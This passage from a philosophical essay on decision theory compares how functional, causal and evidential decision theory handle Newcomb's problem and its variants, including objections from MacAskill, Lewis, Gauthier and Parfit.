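3. For each match, find the best plan on the assumption that adopting it also fixes what the other process does, and weight the result by the probability that the match is real.
4. Adopt the best plan found if it beats the default. Otherwise follow CDT.

The second step uses ordinary methods of comparison. Identical code on two machines is an easy case. Two chess programs that always choose the same move are equivalent for most purposes, however differently they work inside. If the agent can't look inside a process, they can feed it many inputs and look for any where its output differs from their own decision. For a predictor with an impressive record, they would want a randomised trial, like the one with the essays.

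No plan the agent could adopt would change their nationality, so an agent facing the nationality predictor takes both boxes. A Scot who one-boxes because they believe the predictor is modelling them has overestimated the predictor.

For the full simulator, the match is obvious and valuable. For the simulator that the agent can detect, the best plan has two parts, one for each situation, and the procedure finds it without changing the rules.

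The shrewd judge is harder. Let p be the probability that her forecast matches the agent's reasoning, and b the probability that she fills the box if it doesn't. The third step then gives:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000,000b(1 − p)
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000b(1 − p) + 1,000

One-boxing is better whenever p is above 0.001. Yet the proposal's conclusion is that the agent should usually take both boxes, because a judge's gut instinct is limited and it is hard to convey to her that the agent will one-box only if she is sharp enough to see it. That conclusion doesn't follow from the four steps with the standard prizes, since a judge who deserves to be called shrewd surely has more than one chance in a thousand of following the agent's reasoning. It would make sense if the transparent box held $500,000, because one-boxing would then be better only if p exceeded one half.

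Pragmatic FDT also makes the right choice depend on what the agent can find out. Two people facing the same predictor may both be right to choose differently because only one has spotted the match. This seems acceptable for a theory of what limited agents should do. Pragmatic FDT gives up FDT's aim of specifying which dependencies are real and leaves the agent to judge each case.

### Does the advice jump at an arbitrary point?

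MacAskill's discontinuity objection starts with a physical process, something like the lesion, that tends to make people one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose the process works through a second person, who looks for the process in the agent and puts in the money if it is there. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, because the second person is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that involving another person should matter so much. That person could also be anyone from someone who doesn't understand the task to a genius, and at some level of sophistication FDT's recommendation would suddenly switch from two boxes to one.

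A supporter of FDT can reject the presumption about the middleman. Someone who checks for a lesion doesn't model the agent's reasoning any more than the lesion does, so FDT should recommend taking two boxes in both versions.

The sliding scale from dunce to genius needs a different answer. Under pragmatic FDT, the advice does change along the scale, and it can change more than once. The agent should take both boxes against a crude predictor, one against a simulator, and both again once the agent can detect the simulation. The advice changes when a usable link between the agent's reasoning and the forecast appears or disappears.

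An agent who is slightly wrong about p near the point where the advice flips also loses very little. In the calculation for the shrewd judge, one-boxing becomes steadily more valuable as p rises, and the two options are worth the same at p = 0.001. Any theory that compares expected values has flips like this, including CDT, whose advice in Weber's model changes at the same figure.

That answer works if being a model of someone comes in degrees, or if the agent's confidence that it is being modelled does. MacAskill also imagines making the physical process slightly more complicated at each step until it resembles a predictor, and he finds it implausible that any single tiny change should matter. This objection applies to the original FDT, because that theory requires a fact about whether the process depends on the agent's procedure. Pragmatic FDT requires only a probability, and a tiny physical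 change should seldom alter a reasonable estimate of it by much.

### Rewarding a choice and rewarding a theory

For any decision theory, one can easily invent a predictor that punishes its followers and rewards everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. If a reliable predictor enriches everyone who follows this rule and punishes everyone else, alphabetical choosers will prosper, but that doesn't make the rule a good way to make decisions. A reader of *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's critique, made the same point with the example of a government that tortures believers in FDT. Since such examples can be constructed equally well against every theory, they can't help us choose between theories.

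Defenders of CDT suspect that Newcomb's problem is a trick of this sort. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because the payoff doesn't depend on how people reach their decisions. Someone who predictably takes one box out of superstition also gets the million. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they know of where the agent's beliefs are accurate.

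Schwarz's demon in Newcomb's Revenge, who gives $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in the ordinary problem, is a test case for this definition. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, and committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 while committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, since each predictor favours people with a certain disposition. The definition does distinguish the two, because Newcomb's predictor responds to what the agent does with the boxes in front of them, while the demon responds to what they would do in the ordinary problem. Someone who would one-box there cannot win the million by any choice in the demon's game.

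The definition of a fair problem has a gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit. Suppose a predictor has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and followers of other theories may win. This seems unfair to her, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to convert such a problem into its equivalent for another theory. Pragmatic FDT has the same weakness, because a predictor could reward the agent for taking whichever option the procedure ranks second.

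MacAskill argues that a claim to be best in a class nobody can define is weak. He also argues that it begs the question even in the standard cases, because each theory gets the most expected utility by its own way of calculating it. He is right that the claim is unproven, but the distinction still has a modest use in excluding torturers and alphabet-lovers, whose existence would show which theory is safe to hold but not which choices are good.

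The complaint of unfairness is harder to defend when the predictor has ordinary motives. Yudkowsky's example is the selfish driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. To this driver, travellers might as well be black boxes, some of which produce $100 in town and some nothing, and the driver doesn't want to carry the ones that produce nothing. The driver isn't trying to reward irrationality or punish a theory.

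### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so clever. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. He says the predictor "pre-rewarded" irrationality, rather than "rewarded" it, to avoid suggesting that the irrational act caused the reward.

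Lewis had hoped to show that both sides must accept this reply, since a good enough predictor could surely pre-reward irrationality whatever rationality turned out to be. He concluded that he couldn't. Suppose the predictor changes sides and announces that from now on it will put in the million only for people who make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If it is never wrong and the agent believes the announcement, there are three possibilities:

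- One-boxing is the irrational choice. The box is then full for one-boxers and empty for two-boxers, which makes one-boxing the choice that EDT recommends.
- Two-boxing is the irrational choice. The box is then full for two-boxers only, which makes two-boxing the choice that EDT recommends.
- Neither is irrational, because EDT values them equally. The box is then always empty, which makes two-boxing better by $1,000.

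Each possibility contradicts itself, so the announcement can't be true. A predictor can enrich people who defy EDT only by surprise. One-boxers may therefore go on treating wealth as a sign of rationality and two-boxers may go on denying that it is one, which Lewis calls a standoff.

*Poor one-boxers*, a 2012 post on Schwarz's blog, comes close to the reversal that Lewis thought impossible. It describes a pensioner who cares only about what they can spend today. Each morning they get $1,000 if they took both boxes the day before and $100 if they took one. They then face a Newcomb problem with $10 in the transparent box and perhaps $100 in the other. EDT recommends taking one box, because today's pension has already arrived and the agent doesn't care about tomorrow's. One-boxers usually have $200 to spend and two-boxers usually have $1,010. Lewis's proof doesn't apply because the reward for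 each choice goes to a later self that the agent doesn't care about. The post agrees that it would be unfair for two-boxers to taunt one-boxers about the difference.

EDT also stops recommending one-boxing when the agent can see the money. Yudkowsky quotes a case by Gibbard and Harper in which people open the opaque box first and then decide whether to also take the visible $1,000. Of a million people tested, 10,000 found a million dollars, and only 100 of those took the extra thousand. Both CDT and EDT recommend taking it, so by both theories nearly all the millionaires were irrational. Gibbard and Harper concluded that something must be wrong with the argument from riches. Yudkowsky concludes instead that leaving the thousand is right.

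In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer, Chloe, look for a better answer to the taunt. She ends up arguing that the sign of rationality is the wealth a person creates in the long run, which may differ from the wealth they end up with. On this measure, a one-boxer who leaves $1,000 behind has done worse than someone who takes everything in a room with less money. But a one-boxer will not accept that the room's contents should be taken as given, so the measure is more useful for explaining Chloe's view than for winning the argument.

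### Acting on the disposition it pays to have

Many one-boxers don't argue from evidence. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both are transparent, a case where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that being committed to one box makes the million likely to be there.

David Gauthier defended a general version of this idea. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) explains it with Gregory Kavka's puzzle about nuclear deterrence. A country can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation after an attack would be pointless slaughter. Gauthier reasoned that forming the intention is rational because it has the best expected results. He also held that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so he concluded that retaliating must be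 rational too. By the same reasoning, if being disposed to one-box has the best expected results, one-boxing is rational.

Mark Vorobej objected that a disposition to retaliate benefits a country before an attack, but a disposition not to retaliate benefits it afterwards. If an act is rational because it follows from the best disposition to have, the country should drop its disposition to retaliate as soon as deterrence fails. In Newcomb's problem, the best disposition likewise changes once the box is closed. Gauthier answered that a disposition deters only if the country would keep it even when dropping it would be convenient. MacIntosh accepts that such a disposition would be useful but denies that this makes the later act rational. He thinks the country should change its preferences so that it would actually want to retaliate.

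That suggestion also applies to Newcomb's problem. An agent who came to dislike taking the visible $1,000 more than they valued the money would one-box under CDT. The change would get them the million only if it happened before the predictor examined them and the predictor could detect it.

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a version of Derek Parfit's objection to Gauthier. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself, and everybody can tell. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and everybody can tell this too. Tom leaves him alone until one day, through a mental glitch, he makes the threat again. Joe ignores it and both men die. Chappell argues that taking the pill was a good idea but ignoring the threat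 was a terrible one.

A commenter on Chappell's post observed that Joe needs Tom to believe that Joe will ignore threats. Actually ignoring them matters only because Tom can't be fooled. The better a predictor is, the harder it is to seem committed without being committed. Joe's trouble comes from wanting the benefits of a commitment without its one bad consequence.

MacAskill proposes to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, using CDT for both. Betraying may be the best act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the best sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, for instance because others can see what sort of person one is. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a single standard. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it is rational to act as though one had, which doesn't require the resources and foresight that binding does. Yudkowsky concedes that an agent who is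 warned in time and able to bind themselves does just as well. The two approaches therefore produce different results only when the problem arises without warning.

Parfit's objection doesn't affect much of the case for one-boxing. Joe can see the bomb, and EDT agrees with Chappell that he should reach for the shoe polish. When the box is opaque, the agent can't see what is in it, and EDT recommends one-boxing without appealing to dispositions. The objection is a problem for FDT and for Schwarz's students, who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million.

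### What the predictor's motives add

Suppose the agent already knows how the predictor works, how accurate it is about one-boxers and about two-boxers, and that they will never meet again. The predictor's motives, whether curious or malicious, then make no difference to what the agent should choose. CDT still recommends taking both boxes if the choice can't affect their contents. EDT's recommendation depends on the predictor only through the two accuracies, and FDT's only through the link between the forecast and the agent's reasoning.

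Agents rarely know that much, but the predictor's incentives can be evidence of its method. Suppose an English agent is almost sure that the predictor goes by nationality and puts the chance that it is a simulator at only one in 2,000. That is below the threshold of one in 1,000, so FDT recommends both boxes. The agent then learns that the predictor has agreed to pay a $2 million penalty for every one-boxer who finds an empty box. If a simulator is 20 times as likely to accept such terms as a predictor that goes by nationality, the chance of facing a simulator rises to about 1%, and FDT recommends one box. EDT does too, because the agent's nationality is no longer enough to settle what is in the box.

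Evidence about the predictor's motives can also make it less likely that the predictor has modelled the agent. For example, an agent should lower their estimate of that probability if they learn that the predictor's pay depends only on overall accuracy, in a country where nearly everyone two-boxes.

A CDT agent ignores the chance of having been modelled, but the penalty still matters to them because a predictor that stands to lose $2 million has a strong incentive to adjust the box after the choice if it can. If learning about the penalty raises the agent's estimate of the chance of such an adjustment above Weber's threshold, CDT also recommends taking only one box.

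The predictor's motives also affect whether there will be another round. Yudkowsky notes that a CDT agent will give up $1,000 today if this makes the predictor sufficiently more likely to fill the box tomorrow. An increase of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. The agent therefore wants to know whether the predictor has any reason to play again and whether it bases its forecasts on earlier choices. If a researcher tests each person only once, a CDT agent has no reason to leave the $1,000.

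A predictor that returns for further rounds may still give CDT agents no reason to one-box. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, whatever the player did before. Someone who one-boxes five times and then takes both boxes has a 90% chance of finding the opaque box empty, the same as if they had two-boxed every time. A reputation for one-boxing has no value with this predictor, so CDT recommends both boxes in every round.

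Even when reputation does count, a CDT agent can lose its reason to one-box if it knows which round is last. If there are five rounds, it will take both boxes in the fifth, and a predictor that understands this will leave the opaque box empty. One-boxing in the fourth round then gains the agent nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. An FDT agent whose reasoning the predictor follows one-boxes in all five rounds, whether or not it knows the number in advance.

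Finally, an agent may care what happens to the predictor. In a comment under his post on binding, Schwarz wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on assuming that people want only money, when they also care about integrity, reputation and one another. A driver who crosses the desert to rescue a stranger may inspire more gratitude than one who comes for the $100. A traveller who values repaying the driver more than keeping the money will pay in town under CDT, EDT or FDT.
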